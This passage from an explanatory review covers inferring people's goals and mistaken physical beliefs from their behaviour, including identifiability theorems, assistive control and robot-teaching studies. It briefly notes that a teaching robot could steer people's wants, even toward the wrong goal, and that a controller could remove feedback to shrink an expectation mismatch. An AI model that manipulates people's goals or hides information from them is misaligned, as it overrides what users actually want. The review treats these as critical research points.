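$$d = \frac{v_2^2 - v_1^2\cos\alpha}{2g\sin\alpha}, \qquad \mu_b = \frac{v_1^2}{2gd}.$$

The analyst recovers both the goal, a target of 2.0 m, and the believed friction, 0.30, from speeds of 3.43 and 3.95 m/s. This works because friction cancels out of $v_2^2 - v_1^2\cos\alpha$, which then depends only on the distance and the slope.

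Estimating the target this way takes a lot of data, though, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two large squares. A slope launch that is only 1% too fast shifts it by 16 cm. If launch speeds vary by 10%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2 m after one launch on each surface, and 0.2 m after 100 on each.

A bigger problem is that the person may also misjudge the slope. If they take its sine to be 0.15, they launch at 4.19 m/s. An analyst who puts this speed into the same formula, with the real sine of 0.1, gets a believed friction of about 0.20 and a target of about 3.0 m. The analyst would conclude that the person has the physics right and wants the puck to go 3 m, when they want it to go 2 m and are wrong about both friction and slope.

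Sliding the puck down the slope as well gives a third equation for the three unknowns, but the two explanations still predict almost the same speeds:

| Believed friction | Believed sine of the slope | Intended distance | Level launch | Uphill launch | Downhill launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 m | 3.43 m/s | 4.19 m/s | 2.40 m/s |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 m | 3.43 m/s | 4.20 m/s | 2.41 m/s |

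Multiplying the distance by 1.5 and dividing both beliefs by 1.5 leaves every speed nearly unchanged. The small differences come only from $\cos\alpha$, which hardly varies on gentle slopes. In principle the three launches identify all three unknowns, but nobody could measure the speeds precisely enough to recover them.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The slope calculation also assumes that the person plans sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that people's behaviour doesn't constrain what they want at all without some assumption about how they plan.

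They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. In the puck example, this planner describes a person who launches the puck at 3.43 m/s no matter where they want it to stop.

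The theorem holds even if the observer can predict the person's every action, so more data doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, there is some reward consistent with the person's behaviour for which the helper loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

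- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants only to perform the very actions they perform.
- The person wants to avoid those actions and always does what they least want.

A program can construct each of these from the observed policy with a few extra instructions. A realistic account must also describe the person's particular biases, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally. They do show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who competently pursues a goal from one who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

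### What a few physics parameters assume

The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a few physics parameters, because such a model fixes almost everything about the planner. It assumes that the person follows the soft-optimal policy under internal dynamics of a known form, with the same constants in every task, so only the values of those constants are unknown. These assumptions rule out the person who always launches at 3.43 m/s, because a soft-optimal person who wanted a different distance would tend to choose a different speed. They also rule out the person who pursues the opposite of what they want.

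The assumption here is that the person's systematic errors come only from wrong constants, such as those for gravity or friction. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable planning and can't be established from behaviour alone.

The reward must be restricted too. Rawat and Rust point out that, even with the planner fixed, the reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$ always reproduces the observed choices. In the earlier puck example, the person chose 3.43 m/s 82% of the time and the speeds on either side 9% of the time each. This reward gives them −0.2 for 3.43 m/s and −2.4 for either neighbouring speed, wherever the puck stops. It fits the choices perfectly for any belief about friction, so if it were allowed, that belief could not be inferred from the choices. The slope calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the person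 cares only about where the puck stops and wants the same distance on both surfaces.

Rawat and Rust also explain the problem by counting unknowns. For the 7-by-7 grid with four actions, their formula gives 9,752 unknown numbers across the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor. A complete record of how often the person takes each action in each square supplies only 147 numbers. Rawat and Rust note that researchers commonly get around this by assuming that a few parameters describe the reward and the beliefs. In some tasks, researchers can also treat the reward as known.

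Having few parameters doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the two unknowns of the level puck show. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) gives a simpler case, a controller that never applies any input. It would behave the same whether it was minimising the square of the input or its fourth power.

Noise in a person's choices can help distinguish mistaken physics from what they want. If someone with a 2 m target always picked the launch speed that looked best to them from the four in the earlier example, they would choose 3.43 m/s for any believed friction between 0.25 and 0.35. Someone who sometimes picks another speed reveals more about their belief, because a belief near 0.25 makes 2.80 m/s the more likely alternative and a belief near 0.35 makes it 3.96 m/s. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reports the same effect in experiments where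 people judged which of two cages a sample came from. Perfectly consistent choices fit a continuum of beliefs, but noisy choices identify all four parameters of the model. In practice, very noisy choices can still make it hard to recognise a person whose beliefs are correct.

### Watching the same person in two environments

Even an analyst who knows exactly what the person believes can't fully determine their reward from one environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, which is that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a *potential*, a score attached to each state. For any such score $h$, the reward

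$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

leads to the same choices as $r$. It pays the person the score of the state they expect to reach and charges them the score of the state they leave. Over a long sequence of moves the payments and charges cancel, except for the charge at the start, which no choice can change.

The cancellation depends on which states the person expects to reach, so a change in the dynamics can expose the difference between $r$ and $r_h$. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this result and studies which environments minimize the number of demonstrations an analyst needs.

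The slope calculation uses the same idea, but these theorems assume the dynamics are known. For someone with false beliefs, the method works only if that person believes the two environments differ. If the person doesn't notice the slope, they launch at 3.43 m/s on both surfaces, and the formula gives a target 3 cm away and a believed friction of about 20. An analyst would notice that these values are absurd. If the person notices the slope but misjudges it, the formula gives a wrong answer that looks plausible.

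The theorems also don't cover cases where the analyst knows neither the reward nor a constant that the person carries from one task to another. The analyst then has to check the particular equations, as with the puck.

### Marking the target

The simplest way to separate a person's beliefs from their wants is to give them a target. If the analyst marks a target 2 m away on the level table and the person launches the puck at 3.43 m/s, they believe the coefficient of friction is 0.30. If the analyst then marks a target 2 m up the slope and the person launches at 4.19 m/s, they must believe the sine of the slope angle is 0.15. The analyst can then use these beliefs to work out where the person wants the puck to go when there is no mark.

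In some tasks, the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) infer how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win, and they describe the server's beliefs with a limited number of parameters.

One marked target is enough to fit a single friction value but not a free-form table of beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that with only one training task, the fit can settle on internal dynamics in which every action leads to the best possible next state, such as the target itself. These dynamics can't explain consistent choices, because a person who believed in them would have no reason to prefer one action to another. A table can easily explain the choices by making only the actions the person took look successful, but it is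 just as uninformative.

The researchers' main remedy is to use several tasks with different targets. The person's internal dynamics don't depend on the target, so if they seem to believe that the "left" button leads to the top corner when the target is there, that belief must also explain what they press when the target is at the bottom. Each new target rules out more of the false tables of what the person thinks each button does.

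They also tried the restriction described earlier, that the person expects only outcomes some available action could really produce. They call it an *action-intent prior*:

$$T_\phi(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a^{\text{int}})\, f_\phi(a^{\text{int}}|s,a).$$

Here $a$ is the button the person presses and $a^{\text{int}}$ is the action they intend to take. The function $f_\phi$ gives the probability of each possible intended action.

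This restriction works better when a person confuses buttons than when they have a physical constant wrong. In the puck example with four launch speeds, a person who believes friction is 0.3 expects the slowest launch to send the puck 0.67 m. Every available launch actually sends it at least 1 m, so the prior would exclude the person's true belief.

### Results on the grid

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on their two simulated grid users, one confused about the buttons in the same way everywhere and one whose confusion varied across the grid. They varied the number of targets from 1 to 49, with 1,000 attempts at each, and measured how well the fitted table predicted the next state the user expected.

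More targets made the fitted beliefs more accurate. Beliefs were also much easier to recover for the user whose confusion was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior improved accuracy for that user, but it had a "varying effect" for the user whose confusion differed from place to place.

The paper's main text says the prior helps when the user's beliefs are similar to reality, while the appendix says it can help when those beliefs are wrong in a systematic way, such as when the user confuses the buttons in the same way everywhere. The appendix's description fits the experiment better, because a user who is wrong about the buttons in every square doesn't have beliefs similar to reality.

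The prior's failure to help reliably is surprising because its assumption was correct for both users, who each expected every button to do what some other button really did. A correct assumption should narrow the search, and Reddy and colleagues don't explain why this one didn't help more. An analyst therefore can't count on such a prior just because it is correct.

### Beliefs first, or both together?

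In another grid experiment, Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of learning an unknown reward from a user who mixed up the buttons. They judged each by how much of the real reward a policy would collect if it pursued the inferred reward.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Assume that the user understands the buttons | Failed to learn the reward |
| Estimate the user's beliefs and reward together | Better than random, but much worse than learning the beliefs first |
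| Learn the beliefs on tasks with known rewards, then infer the new reward | Learned accurate rewards |

The last approach has an advantage in this comparison because it uses extra demonstrations on tasks whose rewards the analyst knows. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this information is useful than that one order of estimation is better.

A bias the analyst knows about can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. Chan and colleagues give an example of two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the analyst can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

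A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues objected that people who badly misunderstand the dynamics will usually adapt their rewards to match, so the analyst should learn their rewards and their beliefs about the dynamics together. The reviewer also thought it unfair to compare the method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which makes different assumptions, and asked for a comparison with a method that learns both.

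The published paper includes the comparison the reviewer requested, in the middle row of the table. Reddy and colleagues add that their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that not knowing the rewards usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in support. But one poor result for one joint method on a grid doesn't show that joint learning is hopeless.

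Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a more favourable picture in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted or inconsistent over time. Four were wrong about the physics, overestimating or underestimating how likely a move was to go as intended, and two of these four also chose their moves with some randomness.

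The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the person's whole planner, without assuming any particular bias, then used it to infer rewards. Each score below is the share of the maximum reward that a policy would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column averages the researchers' results for the four people with false beliefs.

| How the analyst infers the reward | All 12 people | Four with false beliefs about the dynamics |
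|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Assume noisy but unbiased choices | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Learn the planner on known rewards first | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Learn both together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learn both together with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Joint learning almost completely failed without a sensible starting point. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since nothing leads the network to model a person as seeking rewards rather than avoiding them. With a near-optimal start, joint learning did nearly as well overall as learning from known rewards, and it did better in all four cases where people had false beliefs about the dynamics.

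Shah and colleagues suggest that joint learning sometimes did better because it started from the assumption, correct for most of these people, that they were close to optimal. That probably explains much of the contrast with Reddy and colleagues' experiment, since someone who misjudges the chance of slipping still heads roughly the right way, while scrambled buttons may send a person the wrong way. Starting from the assumption that people are near-optimal is therefore a reasonable substitute for knowing their rewards when their misestimate is small, as it might be for a slightly wrong friction coefficient.

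The same study supports using a few parameters where possible. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact model of planning recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Learning the whole planner lost more accuracy than it gained by allowing for unknown biases. But an exact model has to match the person. The same model recovered only 8.7% for simulated people who chose noisily but had no other bias.

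None of this addresses the reviewer's claim that people adjust their goals to what they think they can do. If that happens during the marked-target tasks, the "known" reward is wrong. Launches of 3.43 m/s on the level and 4.19 m/s up the slope imply false beliefs about friction and slope only if the person is aiming at the 2 m mark. Someone who judges both correctly but aims for 3 m would launch at almost the same speeds.

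Another reviewer asked how an analyst could get a person to pursue a specified reward in a real application. In a game like Lunar Lander, the rules state the goal, but a player who finds the spacecraft too hard to control may give up on the flags and just try to land without crashing. An analyst who assumes this player is still aiming for the flags will try to explain the player's new behavior as a mistake about physics.

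## Does correcting for mistaken physics help people control a machine?

An analyst who has worked out what wrong value someone assumes for a physical constant can build a correction into the machine. Suppose a device launches the puck and the person only sets the speed. They believe the friction coefficient is 0.3 and ask for 3.43 m/s, expecting the puck to travel 2 m. The real coefficient is 0.2, so the device launches the puck at 2.80 m/s instead, and it stops at 2 m.

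The device doesn't need the target's location. Someone with this belief always expects the puck to travel two thirds of its real distance, so the device can multiply every requested speed by $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. Reddy and colleagues call this idea *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*. It is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and an algorithm control a machine together. They point out that earlier methods needed a description of the task or feedback from the user about how well it was going. Transfer needs known goals only during an earlier stage, when the algorithm learns the user's beliefs through inverse soft Q-learning.

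### From the expected outcome to the action

When the user gives the input $a_t^h$ in state $s_t$, the machine carries out

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(T_\phi(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t^h)\;\|\;T^{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a)\right).$$

The first distribution contains the outcomes the user expects from their input, and the second contains the outcomes that action $a$ would produce. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the second distribution predicts outcomes drawn from the first. It is zero when the two are identical. The machine tries every available action in its model of the real dynamics and chooses the one with the smallest divergence.

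Take the simulated arrow-key user who ignores inertia. The point is at 0.50 and moving right by 0.02 per step when the user presses the right key, which has a strength of 0.01. The user expects the point to move to 0.53 and stop there. The machine has four options:

| Action | Next position | Next horizontal velocity | Next vertical velocity | Distance from the expected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
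| Right | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Up or down | 0.52 | 0.02 | ±0.01 | 0.024 |
| Left | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.014 |

Left comes closest, so the machine does the opposite of what the user pressed. This makes sense because the point is already moving too fast to stop at 0.53 without braking.

The last column uses straight-line distance because the divergence is infinite for all four actions. Both models predict a single next state with certainty, and no action leads to exactly the state the user expects. On the grid, some action always does, so the formula works there. Reddy and colleagues give no other formula for continuous motion.

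The machine's behavior depends heavily on which measure replaces the divergence. In this system, a key press changes the velocity at once but the position only one step later, so the next position is 0.52 whatever the machine does. The user also expects a velocity of zero after every key press. If the machine compared outcomes by straight-line distance, it would therefore brake whichever key the user pressed, and the point would never reach a distant target. But the simulated user in the published experiment tended to move directly to the target when assisted, so the software must have compared outcomes differently.

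One workable rule is to compare where the point will be a step later if nobody presses anything else. In the example, left is still the best match, since it takes the point to exactly 0.53. If the point is at rest at 0.50 and the user presses right, they expect it to reach 0.51, and a real press to the right would take it there. Under this rule, the user's choice of key affects what the machine does.

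### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Simulated users hold whatever beliefs the researchers give them. In their 2018 study, Reddy and colleagues tested whether transfer helps people by having twelve participants (average age 24) play Lunar Lander. The player steers with a main engine and two side thrusters, and the landing pad can be in any of nine places. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each participant made 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied which came first so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

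Participants who began with assistance hadn't yet produced any unassisted play for the algorithm to learn from, so the researchers based each participant's assistance on a model fitted to the unassisted play of all earlier participants. Afterwards, they fitted a separate model to each person's own unassisted play and checked that it matched the one they had used.

After trying the 100 random combinations of physics settings, the researchers searched over game speed alone. The speed that best explained how people played was slower than the real one. This setting controls how much game time passes in each simulation step, so halving it makes an object falling from rest drop only about a quarter as far in the same number of steps. The researchers thought the result fitted the videos, where participants seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

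With assistance, participants had a significantly higher rate of successful landings ($F(1,11) = 109.58$, $p < 0.0001$) and a significantly lower crash rate ($F(1,11) = 126.33$, $p < 0.0001$). Reddy and colleagues present the rates only in charts, but we can use the $F$ values to estimate how consistent the effect was. With two conditions and 12 people, $\sqrt{F/12}$ is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across participants. This is about 3 for both outcomes, so probably everyone improved.

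The lander's average speed fell by 30%. Participants also went from 18 actions a minute to 84. The researchers think switching quickly between thrusters helped participants keep the lander stable.

Participants then rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight of the ten ratings differed significantly between conditions. These are six of the averages:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | Significant? |
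|---|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | Yes |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | No |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | Yes |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | Yes |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | Yes |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | Yes |

Without assistance, the game carried out every key press exactly, but participants mostly disagreed that it did what they intended. With assistance, the machine could replace their key presses with other actions, and they felt more in control. But they were still far from expert, and tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

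### Wrong physics or slow reactions?

The improvement is hard to doubt, but its cause is less clear. Reddy and colleagues argue that the assistance's success gives them confidence in the beliefs they inferred. But the assistance could have helped in at least two other ways, even if those beliefs were wrong.

The first is that participants understood the physics but couldn't react fast enough. Suppose a lander is falling at 4 m/s, gravity is 1.6 m/s² and the engine pushes upward at 3.6 m/s², so firing it slows the fall by 2 m/s every second. The lander needs $4^2/(2 \times 2)$ = 4 m to stop. A player who knows this but takes 0.25 s to react fires the engine about 3 m above the ground and crashes. A player who reacts instantly but believes that gravity is only 0.93 m/s² also fires at 3 m, because they expect the engine to slow the lander by 2.67 m/s every second.

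The fitted model leaves out delays, so it can account for late key presses only through a false belief. The belief that the game is slow is a natural fit, because acting a few steps late does little harm when little happens in each step. The researchers blame the crashes partly on the game's fast pace. The same participants managed 84 actions a minute with assistance, so they could press keys fast enough, but they may have needed more time to decide what to do.

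A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues raised a similar objection to the grid experiments, asking whether a user who knew the real dynamics might fail to choose the right action in time. The grid users were simulated, so the objection applies better to Lunar Lander.

The two explanations predict different firing heights when the lander falls faster. At 8 m/s, the engine should fire at 16 m. The slow player is still 0.25 s late and fires at about 14 m, while the player who underestimates gravity fires at 12 m. Comparing when participants fired at different speeds could therefore help separate the explanations, but the published study doesn't include this analysis.

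Another possibility is that the assistance stabilised the lander. A machine that imitates a slow-moving lander will tend to keep the real lander slow. The arrow-key example is an extreme case, in which a poorly chosen distance makes the machine brake whatever the user does. Braking and steadying could also help a player whose beliefs about the physics are accurate.

The study compared only assistance with no assistance, so it does not show whether inferring the player's beliefs helped. Testing this would require a third group of attempts in which the machine damped the lander's motion without modeling what the player believed. A fourth could run the game more slowly. If participants did as well in either group as they did with the original assistance, the inferred belief would have added nothing.

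The experiment also didn't show that people differ in what they believe. The pooled and individual fits agreed, so the same setting would have served everyone. This means a new user can get help without first playing 45 attempts unaided. The agreement could mean that all 12 participants misjudged the game in the same way, or that they had similar reaction times. The search may also have been too coarse to detect small differences.

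Another reviewer suggested adding a different task, such as hovering. If players believe that the game is slow, the belief inferred from their landings should also predict how they hover. The study's nine tasks all involved landing and differed only in the position of the pad. The final paper has no hovering experiment, so we don't know whether the inferred belief would predict how players perform a different manoeuvre.

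### When the person is still learning

Transfer can also go wrong if the person's belief changes. Suppose the person launching pucks learns that the friction coefficient is 0.2 and correctly asks for 2.80 m/s to reach a target at 2 m. A device that still corrects for the old belief launches at 2.29 m/s, and the puck stops at 1.33 m.

While the device is helping, though, every puck stops where users expect it to, so their false belief seems true and they are unlikely to learn the right value. *Seminar* (Stojic, 2020), an announcement of a talk by Siddharth Reddy, describes the aim as making the real world feel more like the user's internal model. That suits users only if they will always have the assistance.

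Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, try to correct the belief. They let the physics parameters in the person's head, $\theta_H$, change over time:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\!\left(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world and $u_H$ is the person's input. The function $f_L$ takes the person's first belief and everything they have seen and done since, and returns their next belief. The researchers train a neural network to act as $f_L$, using recordings of people who are still getting used to a machine, without assuming a particular rule of learning.

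The recordings don't include the beliefs, so Tian and colleagues train the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible for a person who plans nearly optimally under their current belief. That would normally require solving a new planning problem at every moment. They avoid this by assuming linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so a formula like the one for the lane-keeping driver gives the best action for any belief.

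The robot then chooses its own input $u_R$ with two aims, which its reward expresses as

$$r_R = -\lVert\theta_H - \theta^*\rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the gap between the person's belief and the true parameters $\theta^*$. The second penalises interference, measured as the difference between the command the machine executes, $u$, and the person's command. In the experiments, $u$ was the average of the person's input and the robot's.

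The robot often teaches by making the machine behave worse. In one simulation, a faulty motor makes a robot arm lag in one direction. A person who gives a command of 0.5 might expect the arm to move by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, but the fault reduces this to 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.15) = 0.14. If the robot contributes an input of zero, averaging the two inputs halves the command to 0.25, so the arm moves by only 0.04. The person then sees a shortfall of 0.16 instead of 0.06, which is easier to notice.

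The researchers tested this on simulated people who learned from every observation and others who ignored small discrepancies. Teaching corrected both groups' beliefs much faster than leaving them alone or disturbing their commands at random. The robot usually stopped interfering once the person's belief was about right, but it had to keep exaggerating the lag for the arm user who ignored small discrepancies, who otherwise wouldn't have noticed it.

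The same method can change what people want as well as what they believe. In another simulation, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only one had room, and the robot steered them towards wanting that one. Tian and colleagues assume in these simulations that the robot is right. If it were wrong about which tray had room, it would presumably steer people just as strongly towards the wrong tray.

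### Teaching people to steer a real arm

Tian and colleagues also tried their method on a real seven-jointed Jaco arm. Participants pointed with an index finger in front of a webcam to move the arm's gripper around four goals in a diamond pattern. The researchers used software to bias the arm in one of two directions, creating two "new" robots for people to learn.

Twelve people steered the arm without help, and the researchers trained the learning model on their data. Ten others took part in the test. Each learned to control one biased robot with active teaching and the other without, making three attempts of about a minute with each robot. Between the two robots, they practised with the normal arm to reset their expectations.

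The researchers couldn't observe anyone's beliefs, so they measured how far each command was from the best one under the real physics. Commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching ($F(1,19) = 12.943$, $p = 0.001$). At first, the robot exaggerated the bias and the arm strayed from the path. Later, participants who had been taught steered closer to the path than those who had learned on their own.

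However, participants' ratings showed no significant difference in how well they thought they had performed ($p = 0.689$) or how well they understood the robot ($p = 0.299$). The researchers suggest that the sessions were too short for them to notice the benefit. The contrast with Lunar Lander also makes sense, because transfer makes the machine behave as the user expects, while teaching at first makes it behave even less as they expect.

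Better commands don't prove that participants' beliefs had improved, because the robot was still altering the arm's motion while the commands were being measured. The researchers report no later test of whether the lesson lasted, with people steering the biased arm alone. The model also assumes that people are unaware of the robot's contribution and attribute everything they see to the physics. Someone who suspected the robot of interfering might learn less from an exaggerated lag.

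The researchers also acknowledge that if a person plans short-sightedly, the network will fit incorrect physics parameters to account for it, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways. The Lunar Lander fit would be wrong in the same way if slow reactions caused the crashes. The consequences are worse when the robot is teaching, because it would be trying to correct a belief the person never held.

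Some errors call for changing what the person sees instead of how the machine moves. *Assisted Perception*, by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, modifies the observations of users who see things late or overestimate distances to obstacles. For example, if someone overestimates every distance by half, a display could show a target 2 m away at 1.33 m, so that they judge it to be 2 m away. Reddy's thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, covers assistance that changes either observations or actions. It then covers model-free reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error without modelling how the system works.

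### What recent systems infer about their users

Recent work on shared autonomy is mostly about goals. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the field's main questions as when to help and how to divide control between person and machine. *Casper* (2025) uses vision-language models to infer what the operator intends. The system in *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation* (2025) selects an object as the target when the operator moves towards it or looks at it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that reveals which goal it has inferred, so that the user knows when they can stop steering.

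Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, show how far this approach can go on a real robot. Twenty participants used a game controller to pick items out of a container with a Franka arm. The system kept a probability $b_i$ for each of six possible goals and updated it from the operator's gaze and steering. It then calculated its own uncertainty,

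$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} b_i \log b_i,$$

which is 1 when all six goals are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. The operator's command gets a weight of $\hat H$, and the inferred goals share the remaining $1 - \hat H$. If one goal has a probability of 90% and the others 2% each, $\hat H$ is 0.27, so the robot mostly drives itself.

This method cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% and the operator's control input by at least 60%, compared with two other shared-control methods. It does not model what operators believe about the arm's motion, and doesn't need to once the robot has identified the goal with confidence, because the robot can then reach the object without relying on the operator's judgement.

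An operator's false belief could still mislead the robot earlier. An operator who expects the arm to stop sooner than it does may keep steering past the item they want and towards its neighbour. The system would treat that steering as evidence that the operator wants the neighbouring item, though the operator's gaze might correct the mistake.

The design of modern robot arms also makes some of these beliefs less wrong. Genua and colleagues treat the operator as setting the arm's speed directly, because the arm's internal controllers handle the dynamics of the joints. The arrow-key user wrongly believed something similar about the moving point, but engineers have made the arm behave that way. This may be one reason researchers who use such arms pay little attention to misjudged inertia.

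Other systems correct the operator's commands without inferring goals or beliefs. For *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded less than five minutes of people operating a real robot arm. They built a simulated operator that copies commands from the recordings, then trained an algorithm in simulation to add small corrections to those commands. In tests with 16 people on tasks such as inserting pegs and threading nuts, the corrections improved novices' success rates and made experienced operators more efficient.

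The only friction their method estimates is the real friction between the parts, which it needs for an accurate simulation. If operators misjudge friction, the recorded commands will contain the resulting errors, and the algorithm can learn to correct them without identifying the cause. It therefore doesn't have to distinguish false beliefs from slow reactions. However, the training needs a reward for success at each task, whereas transfer can in principle help with a new task that nobody has described to the machine.

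In the simulation study *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, Falcone (2026) points out that a controller can't observe what the operator expects, and that if it is designed only to reduce the mismatch between expectations and feedback, it can do so by removing the feedback. Falcone's controller instead infers how far the operator experiences the device as part of their body. Falcone also cites experiments by van der Walt and colleagues (2025) in which conveying a remote environment's mass and friction made operators slower and more forceful. Hiding some of the physics may therefore help people regardless of what they believe about it, which is another reason to compare transfer with simple damping.

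None of these recent systems estimates a mistaken physical constant, and there appears to be no published trial of internal-to-real transfer on a physical robot. The closest is the Jaco arm experiment, which used a model of false beliefs to teach people. The unfamiliar physics in that experiment was a bias the researchers had added in software.

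## How far does a misjudged constant distort what is inferred about a person's goals?

In the puck example, the person overestimates friction by 50% while aiming for a target 2 m away. An observer who doesn't know about this error would infer that the target is 3 m away. If the person overestimated friction by only 1%, the inferred target would be off by 2 cm, which hardly matters.

A misjudged constant may distort the inferred goal more in other tasks. No model of a person is exact, so if tiny errors in the model could produce huge errors in the inferred goal, analysts could never trust the result, however carefully they measured people's beliefs. Hong and colleagues studied how the two errors are related and proved two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging.

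### Two goals that look almost the same

A theorem shows that an observer's model can predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, if the model's small error is in the worst possible place.

In a made-up case, an observer believes that people who want outcome A press the left button 50% of the time and those who want outcome B press it 51% of the time. In fact, people who want A press it 51% of the time. The observer's model is off by only one percentage point, but with enough data the observer will be certain that a person who wants A wants B, however different the two outcomes are.

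Each press favours B so slightly that the observer needs about 35,000 presses, on average, before wrongly judging B 1,000 times as probable as A. After 100 presses, the observer would rightly still be unsure.

A wrong constant can't be tailored to particular situations, because one friction value affects the person's behaviour everywhere. But it can still cause a large error in the inferred goals when the task involves rare events. Suppose a person thinks a short cut along a cliff carries a 0.1% risk of falling, when the real risk is 1%. If they consider a fall as bad as walking 1,000 extra steps, they will take the short cut whenever it saves more than one step. An observer who assumes the person knows the real risk will conclude that they consider a fall only as bad as 100 steps. An error of 0.9 percentage points in the person's belief therefore makes the observer underestimate how much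 they mind falling by a factor of ten.

### When small errors stay small

The encouraging theorem needs some notation. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the person's real reward, such as the position of a target, and $\hat\theta$ the numbers that the observer infers from unlimited data. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the choices that the observer's model predicts for $\theta^*$, averaged over the states the person visits. If the model satisfies a condition called *strong log-concavity*, then

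$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The number $c$ measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Strong log-concavity means $c$ is above zero everywhere, so the fit has a single peak with no flat stretches.

No model can predict the person's choices better than the true probabilities of those choices do, so the real reward $\theta^*$ fits worse than the best-fitting $\hat\theta$ by at most $D$. Moving a distance $x$ from $\hat\theta$ worsens the fit by at least $c x^2/2$, so $\theta^*$ lies within $\sqrt{2D/c}$ of $\hat\theta$.

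For the puck, the theorem's limit on the error in the inferred target is only slightly larger than the actual error. Suppose the person can choose any launch, and the reward is again minus five times the squared miss in metres. Under the observer's model, launches then scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 0.32 m, which makes $c$ equal to 10. For the person who believes that friction is 0.3, $D$ is about 5.2, so the limit is 1.02 m, and the actual error is 1 m. For the person whose friction value is 1% too high, the limit is 2.05 cm and the actual error is 2 cm.

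The theorem also applies to the two buttons, but its bound there is almost uninformative. If $\theta$ runs from 0 for A to 1 for B, $c$ is about 0.0004 and $D$ is 0.0002, so the formula allows an error of 1, the whole distance from one goal to the other. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how large $c$ is in real tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving this mostly unexamined, and note that Hong and colleagues explicitly don't say whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

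### From wrong probabilities to wrong choices

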